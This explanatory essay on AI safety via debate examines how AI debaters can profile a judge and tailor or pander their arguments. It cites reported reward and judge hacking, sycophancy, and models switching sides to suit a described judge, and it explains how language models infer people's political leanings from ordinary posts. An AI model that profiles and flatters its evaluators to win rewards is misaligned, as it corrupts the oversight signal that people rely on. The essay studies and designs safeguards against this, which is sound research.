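# AI debaters that tailor their arguments to the judge, and how to limit it

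## How AI debate works and where a judge's identity enters

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot reliably answer alone. Two AI debaters argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that may come to know far more than the people overseeing them. It remains a leading candidate for scalable oversight. Most experiments since then have used questions with a known correct answer. But on questions of politics, religion and morality, the judge's own outlook can settle the verdict, so a debater rewarded for winning can gain from working out what that outlook is.

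### The game and its reward

Irving and colleagues describe the game in five steps. Both debaters see the question. Each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following a plain-language instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Finally, the game is scored as zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

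"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing over where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Each debater raises only the point that most damages the other's case, so the judge can decide after a short exchange without reading the much larger tree of possible arguments.

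The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who lies has to keep defending the lie against an equally skilled opponent, who needs to point out only one flaw that the judge can recognize. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that training will settle into an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone, and that both debaters will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

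Debaters train by self-play, like the programs that mastered Go. One model argues both sides, training reinforces whatever the winning side did, and its opponent improves along with it. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without holding a debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a second model on people's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The second model would presumably learn those people's leanings as well as their good sense.

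*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the debaters' payoffs formally. V is the judge, x is the question, and a and b are the two debaters' strategies. V equals 1 when the judge accepts the first debater's claim. The first debater's expected payoff is P[V(x, a, b) = 1], and the second debater's is 1 − P[V(x, a, b) = 1]. Because both payoffs depend on V, a different judge makes it a different game, in which other arguments may be best.

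Debate theory mostly sets aside the judge's identity by assuming a good judge. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE (roughly, problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes), even if the judge can do only quick computations. They note that the judges in this model have limited powers but make no errors, so debaters have no errors to exploit.

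Their one experiment used a judge that did make errors, an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two game-playing programs, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% of the time in debates where the liar had to commit to a false label in advance. The lies that still worked were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, for instance, was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues suspect that this came from a rule that let players reveal only nonzero pixels. Still, the programs had full access to the judge and tried out 10,000 continuations before each move, and the lies that worked were those this judge was prone to accept under these rules.

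### Consultancy and LLM judges

Researchers test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with a format that has none. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) calls this format consultancy. A single adviser argues for one of two answers, which is the right one half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. The researchers meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model is trained on people's ratings of its output and can learn to sound right to raters who cannot check. People debated about short stories that the judge had not read, and judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges did equally well with both formats, and the researchers thought the model might have been too weak at both deception and argument.

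Consultancy also removes the opponent, the one participant with an interest in exposing an argument that merely suits the judge. An adviser can therefore appeal to the judge's politics without being challenged. In a debate, the opponent might object, but might instead appeal to the same politics.

The largest of the recent human studies is consistent with the 2023 result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.25% before, 48.75% after). The researchers recorded the judges' prior beliefs but did not pass them to the debaters, so the results do not show how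 judges would have done with debaters who knew those beliefs.

An LLM judge is a large language model that judges debates. It is cheap enough to supply a reward for every debate in a training run, and most training work now relies on one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early demonstration of the claim in its title. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way of labeling rewards, where the judge's verdict is the label and the judge is weaker than the model that gave the answer.

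Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe the reward most concretely in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the model writing a solution as Alice and criticizing it as Bob. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. They sampled the judge eight times per debate. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favor, r, and Bob's was 1 − r. If Alice won six of the eight votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25, before penalties for bad formatting or excess length. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer in training when Bob was present than when Alice trained alone. The length penalty mattered because in early runs without word limits, Bob won almost every time by writing at length. This is a case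 of judge hacking, which means winning through a judge's errors instead of having the better case.

LLM judges also differ from one another. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate when GPT-5.2 judged, and fell from 85.26% to 78.95% when Claude Sonnet 4 did, although the fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .068). A model that replaces human judges still has particularities of its own, and these stay fixed for the whole of training.

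### When there is no answer key

Every accuracy figure so far depends on someone knowing the right answer. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for that reason. They could see the reward rise while correctness fell, so they could tell when the model had begun to exploit the judge. On a question such as whether a city should allow people to sleep in its parks, they would have seen only the reward rise. The judge's verdict is the only signal on such a question, so the training statistics look the same whether a debater has found better reasons or learned to appeal to the judge's sympathies.

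Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed. They have not tested debate training there, and they expect that an LLM judge may find it substantially harder to tell sycophantic or merely plausible argument from sound reasoning when there is no objective truth to anchor it. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it addresses, at the cost of accuracy or consistency.)

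A small experiment shows how much a verdict can depend on the judge. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), two AI debaters, an empiricist and a supernaturalist, argued over whether free will exists. The researchers kept the debaters, their starting beliefs and the topic the same, and changed only the standard the adjudicator used for scoring. Under a standard of pure logic, the supernaturalist's arguments failed. Under a purely ethical standard, which favored the idea that moral responsibility requires free will, the same general arguments won most of the debates. The experiment covered one topic, with ten debates per standard, and the researchers wrote the standards into the adjudicator's configuration. Human judges also apply standards, but they don't announce them and perhaps can't state them.

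Irving and colleagues, who introduced AI debate, devote a section to the possibility that people believe whatever they want to hear. They cite psychological work on belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They also ask whether people will be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments", and leave experiments on value judgments with biased judges to future work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks a related question, whether true claims still have an advantage when statements are not easy to check. The theory still has this gap. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are working on newer protocols with formal proofs, but they concede in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* that the current theorems guarantee nothing for problems without a perfect answer.

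Debate can still be useful on such questions. The park question has factual parts, such as how many shelter beds the city has and what it costs to clear a camp, and an opponent can catch false claims about these as well as about anything else. It is also not always a fault that the verdict depends on the judge's values, since someone's values have to enter. The problem arises when a debater can win more often by tailoring its arguments to the judge, and the people running the training mistake the higher win rate for better argument.

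### From a cue to a changed argument

A judge's identity can affect what a debater argues within a particular debate only if three things happen. First, the debater receives a cue, which is anything available to it that carries information about the judge. Second, the debater forms a judge profile, an estimate of the judge's views or traits, through judge modeling. Third, the profile changes the argument. Any such change is called tailoring, whether or not anyone would object to it. Tailoring includes both accommodation, which helps the judge weigh the question on its merits, and pandering, which wins agreement by matching the judge's outlook.

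Debaters can pick up cues about a judge even when the protocol hides the judge's identity. Michael and colleagues hid the participants' identities from one another until everyone had filled in a feedback form. But the judge began each debate by stating how likely each answer seemed, then updated those probabilities every round and could add comments and questions. The debaters could see all of this. It disclosed little about the judge when the questions were about unfamiliar science fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge began within five percentage points of even odds. On a moral question, the same interface would show the debaters the judge's leaning before they wrote anything.

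Earlier debates can also give a debater cues about the judge. Irving and colleagues argued that remembering past games does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game. Their argument fits a debater that already knows how the judge responds, but one that does not can learn from previous verdicts if it meets the same judge again.

The profile is the hardest of the three to observe. In the training setup of Kenton and colleagues, the model reasons before it gives its argument, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. The profile might appear there in plain words, or it might never appear as text and be visible only in which arguments the model picks.

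An experiment can supply one of these links and measure another. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first established which side each of four models favored on 145 contested moral and opinion questions. They then described to the model a judge whose outlook conflicted with that side, and asked which position the model would prefer to defend. The models often switched to the position that suited the judge, and rarely switched when they got no description. Because the researchers supplied the cue and most of the profile, the result does not show whether a model could have inferred the outlook from a judge's comments. The study measured the choice of side, before any argument began. It also cannot show whether switching would have won more verdicts from the person described, because the model that judged was instructed to be objective and did not play that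 person.

A debater can also learn to fit a judge without any cue in the debate. If one frozen model judges every debate in training, as in the DeepMind experiment, training can build that judge's preferences into the debater's weights. Removing names and comments from the transcript would not prevent this tailoring.

### The park example

An invented example with made-up numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The question is whether a city should allow people to sleep in its parks, and one debater argues that it should.

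The pool has two types of judges, and judges of the same type respond alike to the same appeals. Type A judges (60% of the pool) put care for the vulnerable first, and type B judges (40%) put public order first. The debater can make a care appeal (people with nowhere else to go are safer in a lit park than under a bridge), an order appeal (one permitted area with set hours is easier to police than scattered camps), or a common appeal that depends on neither priority (permitting costs the city less than repeated clearances). All three appeals support the same claim, and all three could be true. The table gives the debater's chance of winning with each appeal if the opponent's speeches stay the same.

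| Appeal | Against type A (60% of judges) | Against type B (40% of judges) | Across the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Order | 30% | 70% | 46% |
| Common | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Whichever suits the judge's type | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The last column averages the results for the two types, weighted by their share of the pool. For the care appeal, that is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. A debater that cannot tell the types apart does best with the common appeal, which wins 55% of the time. A debater that knows the judge's type wins 70% of the time, so knowing the type raises its win rate by 15 points.

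Most debaters would have some information about the judge's type without being certain of it. Suppose the judge asks who will clean the park in the morning. The debater takes this cue as a sign of type B and lowers its estimate that the judge is type A from 60% to 20%. This new estimate is its judge profile. The debater then makes the order appeal, expecting to win 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time. If the judge is actually a type A who happens to care about litter, the debater's chance of winning drops to 30%.

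If p is the debater's estimate of the probability that the judge is type A, the care appeal wins with probability 0.3 + 0.4p and the order appeal with probability 0.7 − 0.4p. The care appeal is more likely to win than the common appeal when p is above 62.5%, and the order appeal is when p is below 37.5%. Since 60% of the pool is type A, p starts at 60%, and a cue that raises it by three points makes the care appeal more likely to win than the common one.

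## Deciding which kinds of tailoring to object to

In the park example, a debater that knows the judge's type wins 15 points more often without saying anything false. A designer has to decide whether that is a fault before trying to prevent it, because a training penalty on arguments that change with the judge would discourage accommodation as well as pandering. When researchers tested informed debaters, judges' accuracy did not fall, but that result does not settle the matter because the park question has no answer key. Writers on rhetoric and political philosophy have long argued about when a speaker may adapt to a listener, and most of the tests a designer could use come from their disagreements.

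### Reasons to adapt to the judge

In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle treats knowledge of the audience as part of a speaker's competence. He observes that a statement is persuasive because it persuades somebody, and that even the most exact knowledge will not convince some audiences. He therefore advises speakers to start from opinions accepted by the judges or by people whose authority the judges recognize. He describes the characters of the young, the old, the rich and the powerful so that speakers can fit their speeches to them. But he limits this fitting to types of people. Rhetoric deals with what seems probable to people of a given type, just as medicine deals with what will cure a class of patients rather than Socrates in particular. The judge types in the park example are types in this sense.

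Aristotle's defense of rhetoric rests partly on the optimistic view that true and just things naturally tend to prevail, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side are to blame. On this view, a debater with the better case that refuses to adapt to the judge is letting the judge down. AI debate rests on a similar hope, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Both hopes are open to doubt because a debater with the worse case can study the judge too.

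In *Commitment in Dialogue*, Walton and Krabbe give a formal account of discussion that includes arguing from the listener's own premises. In a persuasion dialogue, two parties hold conflicting views, and each tries to establish its own from what the other has conceded. A speaker who starts from premises the listener rejects gives the listener no reason to change their mind. A party's commitments are what it has gone on record as accepting, which may differ from what it privately believes.

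Locke wrote in 1689 that pressing a man with consequences drawn from his own principles was already known as *argumentum ad hominem*, a term that now usually means an attack on the person. According to *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Galileo used the term for arguments from premises that his opponent accepted and he did not. If such an argument is valid, the listener cannot consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be false because the premises may be false.

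A view the judge has stated is a better basis for an AI debater's arguments than a profile of the judge. A judge who writes that cost matters most can withdraw that view when a debater relies on it. The profile is a guess at views the judge may never have stated, so the judge has no chance to correct it.

In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls sets conditions for "reasoning from conjecture", which means arguing from premises the speaker does not hold. The speaker starts from what they believe to be another person's religious or philosophical doctrine and tries to show that this person can still support a reasonable political conception, meaning terms of government that free and equal citizens could accept. Rawls requires the speaker to be sincere, to explain openly what they are doing, and to say that they do not assert the premises. He intended the method for clearing up misunderstandings about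 what someone's doctrine allows, whereas an AI debater would use it to win debates on any question.

Later philosophers have argued over whether those conditions are enough. Wong holds that politicians can reason from conjecture if they disclose their own beliefs and intentions and are open to changing their minds. His example is Bernie Sanders, who told an evangelical Christian university in 2015 that he was a secular Jew and then argued from the New Testament that income inequality was among the great moral issues of the time. Clayton and Stevens describe the example in their reply to Wong. They agree with him about what honest conjecture requires but doubt that it will persuade. An AI debater can meet Wong's condition about disclosure but can hardly meet the one about open-mindedness, because it keeps its side for the whole debate and is rewarded for winning.

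Adapting to the judge is routine in competitive debate, the closest existing practice to AI debate. In American high school and college debate, many judges publish their preferences in a statement called a paradigm. It may cover how fast debaters should speak, how much jargon the judge can follow, how the judge treats unanswered arguments, and which arguments the judge is reluctant to vote for. Debaters read it before the round, and coaches teach them to adjust to it. Most participants in Michael and colleagues' human debates came from a university debate team. Judges in those debates could use their comments between speeches to tell the debaters what they still had to show.

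Adapting to a judge's published preferences is easy to defend because the judge chooses what to publish, both teams see the same statement, and everyone knows that the debaters argue sides they may not believe. When one AI debater infers a profile of the judge from their phrasing, only the last of these holds, and only if someone has explained the format to the judge. Published preferences can still do harm, because a judge who announces a dislike of some political argument will probably hear less of it, whatever its merits.

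### Reasons to object

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says that rhetoric is to justice what cookery is to medicine. He calls cookery flattery disguised as medicine. A doctor has studied the patient's nature and the reasons for the treatment, and can explain both, while a cook aims at pleasure without studying either.

In this comparison, Socrates objects to the cook's aim and to the lack of any account of why the treatment works, not to studying the audience. A doctor studies the patient more closely than a cook does, and prescribes differently for different patients. A debater with an accurate judge profile fits neither case, because it would have the doctor's knowledge of the person but use it for the cook's purpose.

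Aristotle says it is wrong to move a judge to anger, envy or pity, since "one might as well warp a carpenter's rule before using it". He approves of courts that forbid speakers to stray from the point. He also thinks flattery works better on jurors than on members of a political assembly, because assembly members decide about their own vital interests and can guard against irrelevant speaking, while jurors decide other people's affairs, listen for their own satisfaction, and give in to whoever pleases them. Someone paid to judge AI debates about a distant city's parks is more like a juror, because a bad verdict does not affect that person.

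In *The New Rhetoric*, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca accept that all argumentation is relative to its audience. They distinguish persuasive argumentation, which claims validity only for a particular audience, from convincing argumentation, which claims to win over every rational being (the "universal audience"). The distinction depends on what the speaker claims for the argument, so an argument that wins over very few people can still be addressed to everyone. A designer might apply this distinction directly by telling debaters to use only arguments they would put to any reasonable judge.

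This instruction is less definite than it looks, because the speaker has to imagine the universal audience. According to a set of notes on the book at McMaster University, the speaker claims that this audience ought to agree, and can disqualify people who dissent. One reader quoted there adds that a speaker may be mistaken about what is reasonable, so even the universal audience can accept a bad argument. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) points out that nobody can get everyone to actually agree, while the agreement people ought to give tends to come only from an educated few who can follow the argument. An AI debater would learn its picture of a reasonable person in training, and if one frozen judge had scored that training, the picture might look a lot like the judge.

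Competitive debate has tried something similar. Judges at the world universities championship are supposed to decide as an ordinary intelligent voter would, setting aside specialist knowledge and strong personal opinions. This instruction is for the judges, who may not manage to follow it, so debaters still have reason to guess where they fail.

Rawls gives a reason to worry about tailoring even when each argument is honest. He thought political justification needs a basis that all citizens can share, and a speaker who gives each group a separate justification has not provided one. In the park debate, care-first judges and order-first judges might all vote to permit sleeping, each group for reasons the other never read.

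### What can change with the judge

Some kinds of tailoring are much more serious than others. The table orders them roughly from least to most troubling, with a ruling on each that a designer could start from.

| What changes with the judge | Example in the park debate | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Municipal ordinance" for a lawyer, "city rule" for others | Allow |
| Background explained | How police clear a camp, for a judge who has never seen it done | Allow if accurate |
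| Order and emphasis | Safety first for one judge, policing first for another, with both points in each speech | Allow |
| Moral framing | Sleeping outdoors as a matter of care, or as a matter of order | Test |
| Evidence omitted | Neighbors' complaints left out for a judge likely to mind them | Test |
| Position defended | Sleeping in any park for one judge, in one fenced area for another | Object |
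| Facts asserted | Different counts of free shelter beds | Object |

Aristotle gives an example of harmless variation in how much background a speaker gives. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only tell Greeks that he won at Olympia, because they know what the prize is. A speaker addressing foreigners would have to add that the prize is a crown, but both audiences end up with the same argument.

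Changing emphasis is harmless only when there is room for every point. Debates have length limits, and when the limit is short enough, emphasizing one point means leaving out another. For example, a debater with 150 words that leads with safety may have no room for policing.

Omission needs a test because advocates routinely leave things out. Debate relies on the opponent to supply what a debater omits, and the opponent will do so if it helps them win. But both debaters face the same judge. If both conclude that this judge cares only about the people sleeping outside, neither may mention what the policy costs, and the judge will decide without knowing it.

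A debater can tailor the position it defends as well as its arguments. In the original design by Irving and colleagues, each debater states its own answer, so it can choose one that suits the judge. When Carro and colleagues told models about a judge, the models often preferred the side that suited that judge. Assigning the sides removes this choice, but a debater can still narrow its assigned position. If it expects a skeptical judge, it can change "The city should allow sleeping in its parks" to "The city should allow sleeping in one park, on weeknights, for a trial year."

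A debater's factual claims include claims about itself. Clayton and Stevens argue that religious believers are more likely to listen to people who share their faith, because they suspect them less of bias or arrogance. A debater rewarded for winning verdicts therefore has a reason to write as though it were a believer. A designer should object to a false claim of shared faith just as they would to a false count of shelter beds.

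### Four tests, each with a hard case

**Publicity.** Would the debater accept other judges reading the argument? An AI debater has no sense of embarrassment to go by, so the designer needs a test with an observable result. One option is to tell the debater that judges of every type will read the transcript, and see whether it withdraws or rewrites the argument. An argument can pass this test without persuading the other judges. In the vacation example from Irving and colleagues, the point about the judge's passport matters to nobody else, but nobody else would object to it.

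A prejudice is hard to catch when the whole pool of judges shares it. Suppose every judge dislikes newcomers, and the debater opposing permission argues that most people in the parks come from other towns and deserve less from this one. The debater would be willing to show that argument to every judge. To catch it, the designer has to include readers from outside the pool, and choosing them means deciding whose objections count.

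Under the **disclosure test**, tailoring is objectionable if the judge would stop finding the argument persuasive after learning why the debater chose it. The test combines Socrates' demand for an account with Rawls's demand for openness. It works well against flattery, which usually stops persuading people once the flatterer explains it.

It can also rule out a sound argument. Clayton and Stevens describe a speaker who meets every condition of honesty and still puts the listener off. Believers may suspect that an outsider's reading of their scripture is biased, find it arrogant of an outsider to explain their faith to them, or take the admission of disbelief as a sign that the speaker privately thinks the faith silly. Schwartzman, who defends reasoning from conjecture, answers related objections about insincerity, cultural imperialism and the speaker's authority to interpret a tradition.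 A designer should therefore ask whether the explanation gives the judge a reason to doubt the argument, rather than whether it annoys the judge. Since disclosure can lose votes, a debater rewarded only for verdicts will tend to leave it out unless the protocol requires it.

One test is **relevance**, or whether the appeal bears on the claim. Emotional appeals can be relevant, so excluding them all, as Aristotle's remark about the carpenter's rule suggests, would be too crude. *Perelman's Universal Audience* discusses an open letter that a survivor of torture under Pinochet wrote in 1999 to Jack Straw, the British Home Secretary, after the Law Lords had granted Pinochet immunity for crimes committed before 1988. The letter appeals to pity, but the suffering is also the survivor's reason for thinking the cutoff unjust.

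In a better version of the test, an auditor removes whatever the argument appeals to and checks whether the claim has lost support. Without the torture, the letter has no case. But if a debater praises the judge's compassion while arguing that people should be allowed to sleep in parks, deleting the praise leaves the case just as strong. It is still hard to decide which appeals are morally relevant, because judges disagree. A judge who puts care first may deny that tidiness is any reason to move someone on, while one who puts order first thinks it obviously is. The designer can count an appeal as relevant if it supports the claim on some outlook that a reasonable judge could hold, but this brings back the question of who is reasonable.

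One criterion is consistency, or whether the arguments given to different judges agree with one another. An auditor can get arguments to compare by running a swap test, which repeats the same debate with only the judge's cues changed. Conflicting facts and positions are then fairly easy to find.

Conflicting priorities are harder to spot. Aristotle advises speakers to guess what their hearers already believe about particular cases and state it as a general truth. He says a man with bad neighbors will agree that nothing is more annoying than having neighbors. A debater could use this advice to tell a care-first judge that no duty comes before protecting the vulnerable, and an order-first judge that no duty comes before keeping public places safe. In context, both statements support permission, but they contradict each other.

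The hard case is when the debater no longer ranks its reasons. It gives one judge only reasons based on care and another only reasons based on order. The two speeches don't contradict each other, but each judge may believe that the reasons they heard are the main ones for the policy.

### The tests applied to the park debate

The care appeal, about safety, and the order appeal, about policing, both pass the publicity test because either type of judge could read both without objecting. Both also bear on whether the city should permit sleeping. If a judge learned that the debater had led with policing because it thought she valued order, she would still have a true claim about policing to weigh.

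It is less certain that the two appeals are consistent, because the order appeal describes one permitted area and the care appeal doesn't specify which parks are meant. A care-first judge may vote for sleeping in any lit park while an order-first judge votes for a single supervised site. Their verdicts would look the same in the training data but endorse different policies. The designer can prevent this by having the debater state the full policy in the same words to every judge before arguing for it.

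A debater that does so still wins more often by matching the appeal to the judge than it could with any single appeal. None of its speeches is dishonest, but its win rate doesn't measure the strength of one case, because it pools two cases that each succeed mainly with one type of judge. Rawls's point about separate justifications applies to the win rate even where it gives no reason to strike out a speech.

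Suppose a judge mentions volunteering with her parish, and the debater infers that she is a Christian. It then uses the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a beaten man whom others have passed by. The debater does not accept scripture as an authority.

The debater could write as a believer and say that our Lord commands us to shelter the stranger. This fails the disclosure test and amounts to a false statement about the debater. The debater could instead say that it does not itself rely on the parable, that readers who do will find in it a reason to help people with nowhere to sleep, and that the cost of repeated clearances gives everyone else a reason to support the same policy. This meets Rawls's conditions on conjecture. It also resembles how he treats the parable, since he expects citizens who cite it to go on to defend its conclusion by appeal to shared political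 values.

The debater might also quote the parable and say nothing about its own view. Competitive debaters do this freely, because nobody assumes their speeches state their own beliefs. A judge of AI debates may not know this convention, and disclosure takes only one sentence, so a designer has good reason to require it.

Disclosure does not make the argument a good one. The parable is about what one traveler owes a stranger, and applying it to what a city should permit on public land takes further argument. The opponent can point this out on the judge's own terms or answer with a passage about the duty to work. The debate may then become a dispute over interpretation in which only the judge holds the faith, and a debater's misreading will go uncorrected unless the opponent or the judge notices it.

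### A working rule

A designer who accepts these results could use the following rule. A debater may choose its words, explanations and order to suit the judge, but the facts it asserts, the position it defends, and any ranking of values it endorses must be the same for every judge. It may argue from a premise that only the judge holds if it says it is not asserting that premise and also gives a case in the same debate that does not rely on that premise. It may not use appeals that are irrelevant to the claim.

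The requirement of a second case adapts Rawls's proviso, which lets citizens bring religious doctrines into political discussion at any time, provided that they offer proper political reasons in due course. Rawls leaves the timing open, but a debate ends with a verdict, so the debater has to give the other reasons before then. An auditor can check much of the rule by comparing transcripts from a swap test, but a person will usually need to judge relevance.

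The rule does not settle whether to object when a debater under a tight word limit gives one judge only reasons of care and another only reasons of order. That probably depends on what the verdict is for. If the judge is deciding something for herself, such as where to go on vacation, a debater that concentrates on what matters to her gives her what she needs. If the verdict will train a model that answers everyone, the same selection teaches the model that the case is broader than it is.

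The rule also doesn't settle what to do when both debaters omit something important, since each speech may be acceptable on its own. It misses a debater that training has already fitted to one frozen judge. That debater may write the same speech whatever the cues, in which case comparing transcripts would show no difference.

Some judges can be persuaded only by a bad argument. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca allow a speaker to give up on an audience that would require ignoble means, but an AI debater in training cannot do this, because its reward depends on the judge's verdict. Suppose that permission is the right policy, and that a judge will accept it only if the debater appeals to contempt for the neighbors who object. The rule forbids that appeal, so the debater loses, and the training process records a wrong answer as the winner. Some designers will accept that error to keep the debater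 from learning to appeal to contempt, and others will prefer to exclude the judge.

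## Measuring what a debater can infer about a judge from text

Often a debater can profile a judge only from what the judge writes, such as comments or questions between speeches. There is little direct evidence on how well AI debaters infer a judge's views from such text, but researchers have measured how well language models guess the traits of people who post online. Models guess a poster's political party better than chance, even from posts that aren't about politics, and they do better with more posts. There is less evidence on how well they guess moral outlook, and almost none on religion.

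### What a judge's words give away

The clearest cue is a stated view. If a judge in the park debate writes that a city should house people before it polices them, neither debater has to infer her priorities. A question, such as the one about who will clean the park, is a weaker cue.

Words can help a model guess a writer's party even when they aren't political. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to guess writers' parties and looked at which words appeared in the posts it was most confident about. These included "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". A word could help even if both parties used it at similar rates. Republicans and Democrats used "abortion" about equally often in debates on health, so the model was probably drawing on the surrounding text.

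A debater that relies on cues about place, class or age has to guess the trait from the text and then the judge's outlook from the trait, and each step loses information. Suppose half the judges in a pool are older and half are younger, and a debater guesses a judge's age group correctly 60% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of older judges put order first and 60% of younger judges put care first. If age is the debater's only clue to the judge's outlook, it gets the outlook right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely better than a coin toss.

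### How the test works

An attribute-inference test uses text by people whose traits the researchers know from another source, such as a profile page or a questionnaire. The model predicts each writer's traits from the text, often with a confidence rating, and the researchers compare its predictions with the known traits.

The usual starting point is work by Staab and colleagues (2023), whose prompt later researchers still adapt. In the version printed in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the model plays an expert investigator in a guessing game. It gets one author's Reddit comments, reasons step by step, and gives its three best guesses.

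A model's measured accuracy depends on which answers researchers allow. Allowing three guesses is reasonable for a writer's home city, but three guesses would always include the right party if there are only two. *GraphProfiler* (2026) let the model answer "Unknown" and told it not to guess from stereotypes, though it could use concrete hints such as a mention of retirement. Lee and colleagues made the model choose between Republican and Democratic and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The forced choice is closer to a debater's situation, because a debater has to argue however little it knows about the judge. A debater also has no reason to avoid stereotypes if they help it win.

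Accuracy means little without the base rate, which is how common each trait is among the judges. In the park example, 60% of judges are type A, so a debater that always guesses A is right 60% of the time without reading any text. Researchers often deal with this by balancing the sample and reporting macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each group. A group's F1 score combines the share of the model's guesses of that group that are right with the share of the group's members that it finds. With two groups of equal size, random guessing scores about 0.5 and always guessing the same group scores about 0.33. A score of 0.8 means roughly 80% of guesses are correct if the errors are evenly spread.

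A designer should ask the model for a probability when it profiles a judge, because the choice of appeal depends on how sure the debater is. One way to grade these probabilities is the Brier score, the squared gap between the estimate and the truth (1 if the judge is type A, 0 if not), averaged over judges. Lower is better. A debater that says 60% for every judge in the park pool averages 0.24. If it instead says 20% for judges who ask about cleaning, and one in five of those judges is type A, it averages 0.16 on them, compared with 0.32 for a constant 60%.

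A debater's profile of the judge can score better without changing which argument is best. With the win rates in the park example, a tailored appeal beats the common one only when the debater's estimate is above 62.5% or below 37.5%. If a cue moves the estimate from 60% to 55% for a type B judge, the profile has improved, but the common appeal is still the best argument. An auditor should therefore also count how often the estimate crosses those thresholds.

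### Political alignment from ordinary posts

Lee and colleagues used data from Debate.org, a site where users argued for or against a proposition, and from Reddit. The Debate.org data included 22,265 arguments by 3,511 people who listed themselves as Republicans or Democrats. From Reddit, they took about 1,000 people from each of two partisan communities, r/Conservative and r/democrats, keeping only those whose comments there had a positive average score. They collected up to 100 of each person's recent comments outside those two communities. They treated all of a person's arguments in one debate as a single text, and did the same with all of a person's comments in one Reddit community.

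They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model. On single texts of all kinds, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. The best conventional classifiers, which learned from labeled examples, scored 0.612 and 0.579. GPT-4o had no such examples, so a debater built on a comparable model would have this ability without training on judges.

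The researchers then pooled each person's texts. Their most successful method took a majority vote among only the texts on which the model was most confident. The table gives GPT-4o's macro F1 scores.

| Text | Single text | Pooled by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, non-political | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Debate.org, political | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Reddit, non-political | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, political | 0.776 | 0.829 |

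Pooling helped most on non-political Reddit text. Users had 21 such texts on average, and the method used between two and three of them. Most posts contained almost no political signal, but a few contained a good deal, and the model's confidence ratings reflected the difference. Its guesses were close to random at its lowest confidence rating and scored above 0.8 at its highest.

The size of the gain depends on the setup. In a separate benchmark that split the data into fifths and tested on one fifth at a time, the same method scored 0.689 on non-political Reddit text instead of 0.799, perhaps because each person had fewer texts in each fifth.

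"Non-political" here means that the debate category or Reddit community was not about politics, so some of these texts were still political. To account for this, the researchers trained a classifier to remove political-looking texts and tested on the half of users it had not learned from. Pooled scores were then 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit, still well above chance.

The subject of an argument made a large difference to how well a person's party could be guessed. On Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed a person's party almost as well as arguments about politics did (0.742 against 0.750), and science and health came next at about 0.69. Sports, music, fashion and movies revealed less. Guesses were generally better for subjects whose language was closer to that of political debates and whose participants also argued more about politics. AI debates on contested public questions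 are mostly about the more revealing subjects.

### Age, gender and personality

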